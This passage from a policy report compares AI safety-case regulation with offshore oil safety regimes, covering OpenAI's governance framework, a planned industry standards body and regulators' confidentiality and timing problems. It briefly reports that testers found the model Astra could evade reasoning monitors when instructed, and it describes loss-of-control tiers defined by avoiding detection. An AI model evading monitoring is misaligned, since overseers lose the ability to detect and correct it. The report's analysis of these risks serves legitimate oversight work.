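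Australia's planned rules would require companies to identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. The announcement contained no draft law, thresholds or start date. The duties it listed don't require companies to submit a safety argument for the regulator's acceptance, though Parliament could still add that requirement.

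### How OpenAI answers the European and Californian rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its duties under the EU Code and the Californian law. It contains something for each part of a safety case:

| Part | What OpenAI promises | What a regulator would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers models in external use and some risks from internal use | A firm duty to justify each training run |
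| Objective | Keep risk "within acceptable levels" | A limit on the probability of harm |
| Argument | A written justification for accepting the risk, including when it may stop holding | A power to reject the justification before release |
| Evidence | Tests, threat modelling and monitoring after release | Guaranteed outside review, since OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts |

OpenAI quantifies the severity of the risks it covers, which include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

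Under the framework, OpenAI treats a model's performance in a one-time test as a lower bound on its capabilities, because better tools may bring out more. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards.

The tiers for loss of control are less settled, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A model reaches the second tier if it performs about as well as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably avoid detection, including by systems that monitor its reasoning. Testers found that Astra could evade such monitoring when told to, so a regulator would want to know which tier Astra is in and what the consequences are. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI is still developing an approach and expects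 to rely mainly on measures such as monitoring after release. It would therefore struggle to argue before a release that this risk was acceptable.

For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It may skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work, but people may keep using the older model long after the new one arrives. A better rule would allow OpenAI to skip the update only if it was also withdrawing the older model.

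Responsibility is clearer, because OpenAI's Irish company, whose board oversees the risks in the EU, is responsible under the EU rules, and a US company is responsible under the Californian law. OpenAI will publish changes to the framework within 30 days, with reasons for important ones, so a regulator would at least learn when OpenAI had changed its standard, though not in time to object.

### Whether the planned standards body would fill the gap

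A shared definition of acceptable risk would fix the main weakness in these laws, and a planned industry standards body might write one. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

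In July, Hassabis proposed a body for AI similar to FINRA, a private organisation that US brokers fund and that regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Like FINRA, the body would answer to the US government. Fortune (2026) reports that it would write assessment protocols and conduct its own safety tests. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the US.

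The current plan is weaker. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has yet said what enforcement powers the new body would have. Without a regulator like the SEC overseeing that body, a company that disliked its findings might leave.

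The fullest list of its possible tasks comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The body would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety incidents
- clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments
- certify independent auditors.

None of these tasks defines an adequate safety case, though the third comes close. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes it as setting practical benchmarks for the companies' public commitments. For example, if a company had promised to reduce risk to an acceptable level, the body could specify what evidence would show that the company had failed. Certified auditors could then apply the same standard to every member. If the benchmarks covered only how to run tests,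 each company would still decide what results were good enough.

The companies would help write the standard that their own products must meet, which creates a risk of regulatory capture. Some people also fear that the body could become a barrier to entry for competitors, especially developers of open-source models. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulations. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the body doesn't expect to assess Meta's models in its first round. Even a good standard would therefore leave out at least one large developer unless a government made it compulsory.

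### Confidentiality, expertise and time

A regulator that receives safety cases has to keep them secret. A case for a model like Astra might describe jailbreaks that still work, weaknesses in the monitoring and the results of weapons tests, so a leak could help an attacker. Buhl and colleagues suggest that governments set up a secure platform for receiving cases and sign agreements with developers in advance.

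Reviewers could read the safety case on the company's own computers instead of receiving a copy, as researchers from METR and Redwood did when they tested OpenAI's monitoring. This lowers the risk of a leak, but leaves the regulator without its own copy to compare with later versions. Offshore oil and gas companies submit their safety cases through an online portal, and the law requires that the regulator can store electronic submissions in a form the sender can't alter. An AI regulator needs the same protection, because it can't hold a developer to a document the developer can change.

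A regulator could probably manage the number of safety cases. If five developers each released six models a year and each review took six weeks, the regulator would have three or four cases under review at any time. By comparison, Britain's offshore regulator was assessing 31 submissions at the end of May 1996, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*.

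Regulators will find it hard to recruit people who can review safety cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models for the government, but ETV Bharat reports industry concern that it lacks the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. A regulator that borrows staff from AI companies will get people who know the technology but may want to return to their old employers.

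When Britain's offshore safety regime began, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the industry chose 61 priority safety cases, called "exemplars", for early assessment. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that these gave HSE experience with a range of cases, and that its comments would help companies improve later ones. AI regulators could get similar practice with models already in use. Developers would submit a few safety cases, and the regulator would publish its findings without blocking the models' use.

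Time is probably the hardest constraint. METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 appeared weeks after customers had begun using the model. Hassabis's 30 days would be a third of the three-month offshore notice period, for a technology that reviewers understand less well. But developers would press for exceptions to a three-month delay, because competitors release new models every few weeks.

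The offshore regulations reduce this problem by setting different notice periods for different work. A new rig requires three months' notice, but drilling a new well requires only 21 days and some smaller jobs on a well require ten. An AI regulator could demand a full case for a model with new dangerous capabilities, and a short notice for an update that stayed within the limits of an accepted case. When an owner plans to convert a mobile rig to produce oil, the regulator also comments before the design is complete. AI developers could submit a draft before training, so that the final review only had to cover changes and test results.

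The US government has already restricted model releases without such a procedure. In June 2026 it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules, according to Axios. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners, then released it publicly after talks and testing with the Commerce Department. The government was in effect deciding which models could be released, but neither company could know in advance what evidence would be enough.
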